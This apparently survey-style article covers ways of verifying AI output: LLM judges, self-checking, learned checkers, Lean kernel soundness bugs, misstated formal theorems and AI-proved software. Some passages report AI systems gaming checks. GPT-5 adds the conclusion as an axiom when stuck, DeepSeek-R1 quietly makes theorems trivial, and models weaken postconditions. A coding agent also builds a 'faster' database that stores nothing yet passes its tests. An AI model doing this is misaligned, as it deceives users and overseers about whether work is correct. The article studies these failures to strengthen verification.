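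Panels can still help with errors that judges don't share. *GPBam* cites a study of German exam scripts in which the pooled marks of three models were closer to the experts' marks than those of the best single model. Another option is to choose judges that differ more. Hossain and colleagues expanded a bank of six frontier models with five weaker open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The bank's equivalent number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and the accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. That was still below the three-model panel's 93.3%, so a panel's members need to be accurate as well as different from one another.

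Yin concludes that a verdict from another language model is external to the model under test but not independent of it. In Yin's classification of checkers, such a verdict belongs at the lowest level, which carries no guarantee.

### Models that check their own work

Shared errors are a particular concern when the same model writes and checks an answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks. It defined the gain from a check as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and 75% of the answers that pass the check are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from a different model family. One possible reason is that many models already check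 their work as they write, which leaves less for a second check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the outputs from one family, Qwen3.

The results were worse on medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six fairly small models questions about scans and other images, then had each model check its own answers in a fresh session. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. To separate general leniency from a bias towards their own errors, the researchers also had every model judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds that a judge accepted an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it had made the error itself.

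Even when the first answer was hidden and the models had to answer again from scratch, they repeated the original error or gave a compatible answer 79.0% of the time. In a loop where each model revised its answer over five rounds using its own feedback, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong but approved at the end, depending on the dataset, and at most 5.9% were correct.

Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower question. Their method, MirageCheck, has the model find a visual detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival. A fresh session looks for that detail without seeing either answer, and the original answer stands only if the recorded detail supports it. MirageCheck cut false approvals by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the answer.

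Gonzalez and colleagues, however, found almost no tendency for judges to favour proofs from their own model family. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) showed that training can make small models much better at checking their own solutions. But *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that a model may detect that its reasoning is unreliable and still fail to detect that a fluent answer is false.

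### Turning judgement into fixed code

A language model used as a judge can give different verdicts on the same answer from one run to the next, and the reasons it gives may not explain its decision. Ordinary code has neither problem. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) therefore uses a language model to write the checks in advance, as short Python functions, and tests them against outputs already labeled, for example as "correct" or "incorrect".

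The model first drafts several sets of functions. The search then repeats these steps 20 times:

1. Pick a promising set, favouring sets that predict the labels well, contain few functions and have received little attention so far.
2. Show the model examples of the set's false approvals and false rejections, and ask for a diagnosis.
3. Have the model write up to three revised sets, and score each one against the labels.

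The final sets contained one to six functions, so a person can read all of them. The largest gain was on ComplexFuncBench, which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly over several steps. The F1 score of the checks written by GPT-5.4 rose from 30.1 to 85.1 out of 100 on this benchmark. The labelled outputs came from GPT-4.1. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka then applied the checks, unchanged, to another model's outputs for the same benchmark.

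| Checks written by | GPT-4.1 outputs, first draft → final | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite outputs, first draft → final |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 30.1 → 85.1 | 49.7 → 49.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.6 → 96.4 | 23.7 → 74.3 |

The checks from Gemini 3.1 Pro kept most of their value, but those from GPT-5.4 lost their entire gain. GPT-5.4's search had apparently produced checks tailored to GPT-4.1's mistakes, and the new model made different ones.

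Any method that learns checks from labels has this weakness, because the labelled sample takes the place of a specification. Suppose one wrong output in 100 contains a certain dangerous error, and the sample includes 100 wrong outputs. The chance that none of them contains the error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Nothing in such a sample would lead the search to write a check for the error. If the first draft includes one anyway, the preference for small sets weighs against keeping it, since it catches nothing in the sample. The search also scores dozens of candidate sets on the same labels and keeps the best, which favours sets that fit chance features of the sample.

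Errors in the labels also carry over to the resulting code. In this study, the benchmarks' own evaluators supplied the labels. For competition mathematics, they checked only the final answer, so a solution that reached the right number by faulty reasoning counted as correct. Labels from human experts would contain the experts' mistakes instead. The code gives the same verdict every time, but that verdict can be wrong.

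Where written rules exist, developers can start from those instead of labels, as Amazon does with its logic-based checker for company policies. In *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a model turns a policy document into a formal specification in Lean, writes a check for each rule, and proves that the check is sound and complete for that rule. A person then has to review the specification but not the code. The checks still need inputs, such as the date of a booking or the action an AI agent is about to take. If these are not already structured, a language model extracts them from the text and may get them wrong.

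## Mathematics: proofs checked by Lean

Mathematics suits formal proof because most theorems have an exact statement. The obstacle used to be the labour of writing the proofs. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, took about 20 years of human work (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026, Anthropic announced an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 11 days.

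That proof has 13 million lines of Lean code, so people who rely on it are relying on Lean's check. The check can mislead them if Lean accepts an invalid proof, or a valid proof of a different theorem from the one they had in mind.

### What happens when Lean accepts a proof

Lean uses type theory, in which every expression has a type. For example, the number 3 has the type "natural number". A statement is also a type, and its proofs are the expressions of that type, so proving a statement means constructing such an expression. Lean checks the proof by checking that the expression has the right type, much as an ordinary compiler checks that a program never passes text to a function that takes a number.

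Take the statement "if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true".

1. The user writes the statement in Lean's language. Lean treats it as the type of functions that turn a proof of "P and Q" into a proof of "Q and P".
2. A person or a model writes a proof, usually as a series of short commands. A part of Lean called the elaborator turns these into a proof term, which is one complete expression with every detail filled in. Here the term is a function that takes a pair (p, q), where p proves P and q proves Q, and returns (q, p).
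3. The kernel works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the statement. A function that returned (p, q) would prove "P and Q" again, so the kernel would reject it.
4. If the types match, Lean records the theorem, and later proofs can cite it. Lean's main library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems that people have proved in this way.

Proofs can also use axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Of the three standard axioms, one treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, one lets a proof pick a member from any collection known not to be empty, and one lets mathematicians treat related objects, such as 1/2 and 2/4, as the same. Users can add more, and the kernel would accept a one-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from an axiom stating that the theorem is true. A careful reader therefore has Lean print the axioms a result depends on.

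*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows how Lean's editor can mark an invalid proof as complete. Lean had a function for extracting part of a text, and for one extreme input its compiled code gave a different result from its logical definition. Ilunga used this disagreement to derive a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved, and Lean's editor accepted a tiny proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel had no bug, because the proof used an instruction that makes Lean trust compiled code. Lean's printed list of the proof's axioms showed this trust as a fourth axiom after the three standard ones.

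Lean's standard axioms require little beyond what most mathematicians already accept. Lean's type theory was already known to be consistent exactly if a certain extension of ordinary set theory is. The extension adds infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sizes so large that ordinary set theory cannot prove they exist. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove the stronger result that the two theories have the same theorems about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers.

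How much checking a proof needs depends on who wrote it. According to Lean's manual, the marks in the editor are enough for everyday work. For unreviewed AI-generated proofs and any others that may be malicious, the manual recommends a tool called comparator, which compares the proved statement with a trusted copy and rechecks the proof separately from the code that produced it. The strictest option adds external checkers written independently of Lean's own kernel.

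### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old, says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly apply one rule. If the number is even, the rule halves it, and if it is odd, the rule triples it and adds 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains what went wrong. Three days after publication, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", which has no valid proof, and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later.

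The error was a missing check in the code for nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by listing the ways to build its members. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. An inductive type is nested if its definition places the type itself inside another type, as when a tree consists of a list of smaller trees. De Moura, who created Lean, stresses that the bug was a programming mistake and did not affect Lean's underlying theory.

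Nanoda made the check that the kernel had missed, but the older version of nanoda lacked a different check, and the disproof relied on both gaps. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. According to de Moura, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

Two checkers with unrelated bugs protect well against accidents, because an honest mistake is unlikely to trigger both bugs, but less well against someone who knows both bugs and can write a proof that exploits them. Some checkers are also less independent than they look. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had carried over that part of the kernel's design.

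The kernel had needed another repair a few days earlier, for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes (2026) for 22 July. An attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, so anyone using comparator was safe. The Collatz bug was more serious because it could get past comparator too, according to Lean's notes for 28 July (2026). Openwall (2026), a computer security site, quotes de Moura as saying at the time that this "is going to keep happening."

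Lean's developers then searched for more bugs with help from Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. The search found further programming mistakes in the kernel, and the developers made six separate fixes. According to the notes for Lean's next release, comparator run without an external checker would also have missed some of the soundness bugs fixed in that release. Nanoda caught every mistake that Selsam's search had found.

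### Paulson's criticism

Lawrence Paulson created Isabelle, another proof assistant. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs of its own and makes two complaints about Lean's design.

One criticism of Lean is that its kernel does too much. Isabelle's kernel has only a few basic rules, and its developers built inductive types on top of them by proving that the construction works. This is tedious, but a mistake in that work cannot produce a contradiction, because the kernel checks every step against the basic rules. Lean's kernel handles inductive types directly, and the Collatz bug was in that part of the kernel.

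Paulson also objects to storing complete proofs, which a 1970s design called LCF makes unnecessary. In LCF, the programming language lets only the kernel's own functions create an object of type "theorem", so any such object must have come from valid steps, and the system can discard the proof. Defenders of stored proofs say that a second program can check them. Paulson considered this backup cumbersome and thought it might fail too, and he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel missed.

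De Moura published his postmortem two days later. He does not mention Paulson in it, but the bug hunt bears directly on the second complaint, because nanoda worked as a backup and caught errors that the official kernel had missed. Testers had gone looking for these errors, so there is still no known case of an external checker exposing a false theorem that somebody had published in earnest.

De Moura also gives a security reason for storing proofs. An attacker who can run code on a machine can alter its files or memory, and Lean lets proofs run code while it builds them. The kernel should therefore receive a finished proof and check it in a separate process. In the LCF design, by contrast, the kernel runs in the same program as the code it guards against. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, considered a contractor who hides a gap in the verification of an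 operating system, and thought that designing proof assistants against such people "smacks of paranoia". That view was reasonable when mostly mathematicians wrote proofs, but it is harder to defend now that a language model can look for kernel bugs on request.

Lean's developers have moved somewhat closer to Paulson's view on the size of the kernel. They have begun simplifying the kernel's rules and are working on smaller kernels whose specifications people can check more easily.

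### Kernels that come with their own proof

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, October 2026) announced a command that exports a finished proof and rechecks it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can do. With the `--paranoid` option, five kernels check the same proof: the official one, nanoda, lean4lean and two new ones, con-leche and con-ron.

Con-leche is the first Lean kernel written in Lean that has a proof of consistency. Claude models wrote both the program and the proof, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. The proof interprets each type as a set and each proof term as a member of the set for its type, and shows that this works for everything con-leche accepts. The type "False" corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can never accept a proof of "False". This rules out the kind of programming mistake behind the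 Collatz disproof. The added assurance does not slow con-leche down, and it checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

Breitner first tried to build a checker that would justify every step in set theory during checking. Each accepted proof would then have come with its own guarantee, and nobody would have needed to verify the checker as a whole. The prototype could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. Con-leche instead does the set-theoretic work once, in advance. When the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out in November, the Lean community chose con-leche to check it.

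The consistency proof covers con-leche's source code, but a computer runs the compiled version, and the compiler may have bugs. To address this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so a false proof that got through one program would probably fail in the other.

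Some things still have to be taken on trust. The consistency proof assumes that the set theory behind it is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. The official kernel checked the consistency proof, and a bug in that kernel could have let a faulty proof through. This would cause harm only if con-leche also had a real flaw at the point where its proof was faulty. Con-ron would share the flaw because it uses the same algorithm, but the other kernels might not, which is a good reason to keep them. All five kernels also run on hardware that could fail.

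Size may soon be the bigger practical problem. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and some people in the Lean community have proposed libraries of over a billion. De Moura says the current method of exporting proofs to external checkers won't scale to libraries that large, and that checkers will need to recheck only the parts that have changed.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

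The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example of a misstated theorem in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem seems to say that

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

Lean will accept this as a well-formed statement, but it is false. Fermat's theorem is about positive numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample, since 0 + 0 = 0.

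This slip would have come to light because nobody could have proved the result. A slip that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author excludes zero but mistakenly adds a condition that c is smaller than a, the equation trivially fails because cⁿ is already smaller than aⁿ. Lean would then accept a short proof of something that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

An expert can spot either mistake in a two-line statement, but some statements are very long. Buzzard mentions a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, whose statement needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has proved in Lean the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement draws on a library of over 250,000 lines, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that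 matter. Nobody Buzzard had met claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

He thinks the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. If one of the groups were defined incorrectly, the list would probably leave out a group that exists, and the theorem would be false. The argument doesn't cover definitions that are too loose, though, because a list that includes too much is easier to prove complete. To catch those, someone has to read the 5,600 lines, which are only about 2% of the library.

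Often the mismatch between the paper and the code is much more obvious. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, which its models had produced in an average of three hours each. About 290 came with Lean code. According to Buzzard, the code for about 38 of these, or 13%, does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI had said only that the code accompanied the papers, and Buzzard suspects that some formalisations were unfinished on the day of the release.

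For the other 250 or so, Buzzard expects the code to pass the tests he proposes, but at the time of writing nobody had run them systematically. The tests check whether the Lean statement matches the paper's, whether the code compiles, which axioms it uses, and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof. Compiling the code can be demanding too. For the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

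Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website's check of its own 26 Lean files using the same four questions. Six kernels accepted all the files, but 13 statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved, and two files no longer compiled under the newest release of Lean. The printed list of axioms had also changed for eight theorems, although their files had not. Under the new release, Lean produced a different proof of a small supporting fact, and that proof used an extra standard axiom. The theorems were still true, but their axiom lists no longer matched the web page.

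In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman objects to calling such results solved on the day of their release. He believes theorems that Lean has checked, but points out that believing them is an appeal to authority for anyone who has not studied the proof. This is a fair point about mathematical understanding, but someone who only needs the theorem to be true, for example for an engineering calculation, can do without that understanding as long as an expert has confirmed the statement.

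### Models that invent an axiom

A model that both translates a problem and proves the result can easily change the problem when it gets stuck. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, measured how often this happens. They gave 303 logic puzzles in English to two models from 2025, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each puzzle lists premises and asks whether a conclusion follows. The models had to translate the premises into Lean axioms and the conclusion into a theorem, then look for a proof.

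When the models did everything in one pass, the researchers found no sign of systematic cheating. The models usually reported failure when they could not find a proof, even after a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. Of the 124 wrong answers that came with a valid proof, 95 used a faithful translation. A language model classified the translations, so it may have missed some unfaithful ones.

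The results changed when the researchers had the model write the translation first, locked it, and then had the model write the proof. GPT-5 broke the lock by adding an axiom in 107 of 909 runs, or about 12%. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers analysed, the added axiom was the conclusion itself. GPT-5 tended to add axioms after earlier attempts had failed. On puzzles where it did so in only some runs, it averaged 2.06 attempts in those runs and 1.31 in the rest.

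A program can catch an added axiom by comparing the axioms before and after. DeepSeek-R1's errors were harder to find because it made them in the translation. In one puzzle, a premise gave the place where someone had won, but the conclusion was about winning an event, and connecting the two required a further rule. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, could not reach the conclusion and added the conclusion as an axiom, though it then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the event, which made it identical to the conclusion. It had noted in its reasoning that this reading would make the theorem trivial. The final proof was valid and the axioms stayed the same, so comparing them would not show that the translated puzzle differed from the English one.

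A model has much less of this freedom when it proves a theorem built on Mathlib, because the definitions already exist, the list of permitted axioms is short, and comparator can check that the statement hasn't changed. The risk is greatest when a model writes the premises itself, for example when translating a company's rules or a statute.

### When the Lean proof differs from the written one

Even if the statement is right, the Lean proof may not follow the argument in the accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a small example. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The theorem says that p(x) is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that used the factorisation

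p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²,

and asked for the same argument in Lean. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model found it and returned a valid proof, so Lean's acceptance showed that the theorem was true but said nothing about the faulty argument. If anything, it hid the error.

A model that translates written proofs into Lean can be expected to repair errors in the argument, because it keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem. A faithful copy of a wrong argument can never pass. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) tested seven models that specialise in translating proofs. When the researchers changed a value or a step in the written proof, most of the translations did not faithfully reproduce the change.

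Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean version of OpenAI's proof, announced in September, that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up in finite time. These equations describe fluid flow, and a solution blows up when it starts out smooth but stops being smooth. The paper bounds a quantity using four more derivatives of a function than appear in the result. The closest Lean theorem needs five more, so it is weaker because it assumes more. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different method.

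Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. They say that Lean has not checked OpenAI's written proof, but they do not claim that the proof is wrong. The missing check does not matter to someone who only wants to know whether blow-up can happen. But a mathematician who uses the paper's four-derivative bound elsewhere is relying on a result that Lean never confirmed, and needs to check it in the ordinary way.

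### Is faithful translation uncomputable?

Bastounis and colleagues also make a more general claim, that faithful translation of mathematics is harder than any computational problem. Their argument starts with a textbook author who has a long list of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The author picks number e on the list, written p_e, and defines n_e as the smallest natural number n for which the equation

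p_e(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x_k. The author then sets r = 1/(n_e + 1) and remarks that, obviously, (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The algebra is trivial, but n_e may not exist, because the equation might have a solution for every n. In that case r is not a number, the remark has no meaning, and according to Bastounis and colleagues a faithful translator must refuse to translate it. The translator therefore has to work out, for any e, whether n_e exists.

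No program can do this for every e. Mathematicians proved in 1970 that for any program, one can write down a polynomial equation that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program eventually stops on input n. Deciding whether n_e exists therefore means deciding whether the program runs forever on some input. This is harder than the halting problem, which concerns a single input. Even if one could decide the halting problem, checking inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on would never establish that the program stops on all of them. Bastounis and colleagues make the definition of n_e more complicated to get even harder problems, with no upper limit on the difficulty.

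A translator that keeps trying until Lean accepts something will go wrong here. For every n, the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so n_e does not exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function makes n_e equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean accepts the proof. The Lean theorem is true even though the original remark was meaningless.

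The mathematics is sound, but the precise version of the claim covers only a translator that must always give either a faithful translation or a correct verdict that none exists. It does not apply to a translator that can abstain, just as Rice's theorem does not apply to a checker that can answer "don't know". Nor does the theorem establish how often a translator would have to abstain on the texts that mathematicians actually write. Most authors who define a number as the smallest of its kind also explain why one exists, and a translator can translate that explanation too.

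A faithful translator may not have to settle the matter, either. It could write "n_e exists, and (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1", which makes the author's hidden assumption explicit. In 1905, Bertrand Russell proposed reading phrases such as "the present King of France" this way. Producing such a translation is mechanical. Proving it may be impossible, but Lean will then report the missing proof. Bastounis and colleagues could reply that the author never wrote the extra clause, and philosophers still disagree about whether Russell's reading preserves the meaning of ordinary speech. For checking mathematics, though, an explicit assumption is better than a silent default value.

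Lean gives default values to many expressions that mathematicians would call undefined. For instance, 1 divided by 0 equals 0. Reviewers of a Lean statement have to know these conventions, or they may approve a theorem that is true only because of a default value.

A better reason for caution comes from Meta, which announced in spring 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 checked definitions and theorems. Hales lists this among the year's milestones, but Lean experts who looked at the results were much less impressed. Meta reported in its paper that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalised. Jack McCarthy went through them and could not find one without a fatal error. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mostly by using other language models as judges.

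Newer models translate single statements better, as the earlier figures for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 show. Translating a whole book is harder, because one wrong definition in an early chapter affects every theorem that uses it, and Lean will still accept the proofs.

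## Software: AI-written code proved against a specification

A developer who wants a proof about a program also has to state the right theorem, in this case about code that somebody will run. For a single function, the theorem usually consists of a precondition, which is what must be true of the input (for example, that a divisor is not zero), and a postcondition, which is what must be true of the output. The proof covers every input that meets the precondition.

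### Proving a loop

Loops make this difficult because a program may go round a loop any number of times, and nobody can check every case separately. A proof therefore needs an invariant for each loop. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, give the example of a function in the programming language Rust that reverses the digits of a number, or returns 0 if the result does not fit in 32 bits. For a positive number, the loop keeps track of the remaining digits and the result so far. Starting from 123, these are

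(123, 0) → (12, 3) → (1, 32) → (0, 321).

The specification defines the right answer by a rule for finishing the job from any such pair: move the last remaining digit to the end of the result, and repeat until no digits remain. Claude Opus 5.5 found a suitable invariant, which is essentially that finishing from the current pair gives the right answer. Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, list three conditions that an invariant has to meet:

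1. It holds before the loop starts. Here the current pair is the starting pair, so finishing from it gives the right answer by definition.
2. Each pass through the loop preserves it. One pass moves one digit, exactly as the rule would.
3. When the loop ends, it implies the postcondition. No digits remain, so the result so far is the answer.

The proof must also show that the loop ends, which is true because every pass removes a digit. The rule works with numbers of any size, but a signed 32-bit integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647. The reverse of 1,999,999,999 is 9,999,999,991, so the proof must also show that the code returns 0 in such cases instead of overflowing.

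Each condition becomes a proof obligation, a formula that must hold for all values of the variables. Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and Verus, a verifier for Rust, pass these formulas to an SMT solver. This works well for simple obligations, but *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) reports that it is easy to write one that keeps a solver running for hours. Opus 5.5 proved the digit function in Lean instead, writing about 150 lines in about two minutes.

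### A sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose a developer asks for a function that sorts numbers but specifies only that no item in the output may be larger than the next one. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no items in the wrong order. The proof is trivial, and a verifier would correctly accept it.

Closing the gap takes several more requirements. The table adds them one at a time and, for the input [2, 1, 1], shows a wrong output that still passes.

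| Requirement added | Wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|
| Items are in order | [ ] |
| Output is as long as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| Every output value occurs in the input | [1, 1, 1] |
| Every input value occurs in the output | [1, 2, 2] |
| Every value occurs equally often in both | none |

Even the full specification may not be enough for sorting records. A hospital that sorts patients by urgency probably wants patients of equal urgency to stay in order of arrival, but the specification allows any order among them.

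### How well models write code and proofs

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, use "vericoding" to mean having a model write both the code and its proof from a formal specification. They tested nine models on thousands of short tasks, usually with five attempts each. In Dafny, 82% of the tasks were solved by at least one model, compared with 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model in each language solved 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%, respectively.

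Models were still better at writing code than proofs in May 2026, when VeriContest, a benchmark of programming-contest problems in Rust, was published. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from the English description for 92% of the problems on its first attempt. When it was given the code and the specification and asked to add a proof, Verus accepted only 14% of its attempts.

By October, Serbanuta and colleagues had solved this proof task using Lean in place of Verus. Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems for the benchmark's 1,007 problems, at a median cost of $1.20 each. It worked under easier conditions than GPT-5.5, since it could run Lean without limit and submit up to 40 versions of each proof, but 71% of its proofs passed on the first submission. The switch to Lean doesn't seem to explain the improvement either, because Opus 5.5 also solved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest Verus proofs under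 the benchmark's own Verus protocol.

Cheaper models do nearly as well. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none, while its successor Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at every effort setting except the lowest. Pirzada and colleagues used an open-weight model on a single local machine to find loop invariants, and solved 431 of 499 problems in C. Running the model locally matters to organisations that can't send their code to an outside company. A wrong guess only wastes time, because a conventional verifier checks every invariant the model proposes.

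Success rates for Lean also depend on which axioms a benchmark allows. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), Claude Opus 5 at low effort solved 99 of 100 tasks under the benchmark's own rules, but only 87 under a stricter axiom policy. Serbanuta and colleagues allowed only Lean's three standard axioms.

Contest problems are short, and proofs about larger systems used to take years. Langley recalls that the engineers who verified seL4, an operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on design and coding. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего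 ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs rule out memory errors for any input up to 64 megabytes, and the work uncovered hundreds of bugs. The specifications came from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs.

Freedom from memory errors is a convenient property to prove because it means much the same thing for every program, so nobody has to work out a new requirement for each library. The guarantee is limited, though, because a library can be free of memory errors and still give wrong answers.

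### lean-zip and the database that stored nothing

Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells a story from the computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent made a key-value store (a simple database that saves values under names) about six times faster. The new version passed its tests but no longer stored any data. The test values followed a pattern, and the agent's program used that pattern to calculate the expected values.

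A proof can block this kind of shortcut. Lean-zip is a program for compressing files, and ten AI agents wrote both the program and its proofs. One of its main theorems is that, for any data under one gigabyte and any compression level,

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

No pattern in the test data can help an agent here, because the theorem covers all data within the size limit. The equivalent theorem for the database would be that reading a name always returns the value last written under it. Stoica's agent could not have proved this, because its program fails as soon as a user stores an unpredictable value.

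The theorem has a gap similar to the one in the sorting example, since it would still hold if both functions returned their input unchanged and compressed nothing. Lean-zip also has proofs about the compression format itself, but measuring the program's speed takes a benchmark. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes using proofs and benchmarks together. AI agents repeatedly rewrote lean-zip for speed, and Lean rechecked the proof after every change. The resulting program compressed a 212-megabyte collection of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 for a Rust program, though some other libraries were still faster. The agents were under the same pressure for speed that produced the fake database, but the proof stopped them from gaining speed by losing data.

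A blogger then tried to break lean-zip, as described in kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified, then had Claude attack it. More than 105 million test runs found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they did find two bugs in places that the proofs did not cover.

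### Who writes the specification

When a model writes the specification as well as the code, the verifier may have little to check. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an existing method with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The Dafny verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. For these, Dafny had established little more than that the program was well formed and would finish. The method included expected results for some inputs, but Dafny assumes these instead of proving them.

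Vempaty and colleagues' system requires a postcondition that refers to a separate specification, but between 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on two Rust benchmarks. If the tests and tools were correct, the most likely explanation is that the model misstated the requirement.

Models are worse at writing specifications than at writing code. GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable specification for 48% of the VeriContest problems on its first attempt, about half its success rate for code. Models also do badly when given faulty code. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), only about a quarter of faulty programs received a well-formed specification that matched the requirement. When the verifier accepted a faulty program, the cause was more often a specification that repeated the program's error than one that was too weak. Anyone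 verifying existing code should therefore write the specification from the requirements, preferably before giving a model the code.

Users could also state what they want in a restricted formal language, which reads almost like English but gives each sentence exactly one meaning. A system administrator might write "install the web server on every machine in group A", and a conventional program would translate this into logic by fixed rules. The administrator then has to confirm one readable sentence instead of a page of formulas. But such a language covers only one kind of work, and somebody has to maintain the facts behind its vocabulary, such as which package contains the web server on each version of Linux. Serbanuta and colleagues achieve some of the same readability by writing specifications in ordinary Rust, which the engineers who wrote the code can already read.

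### Finding defective specifications

The simplest precaution is to stop the model from changing the specification. Bursuc and colleagues had to screen for models that replaced a postcondition with "true" or added an instruction for the verifier to assume a contradiction, from which it can prove anything. Serbanuta and colleagues required the theorem statement to be byte-for-byte identical before and after the proof.

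A program can also check in a few milliseconds whether a postcondition exists and refers to the specification. This catches missing requirements but not ones that demand too little. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. Its specification is named MaxCorrect but requires only that the result is not negative, so a function that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] passes.

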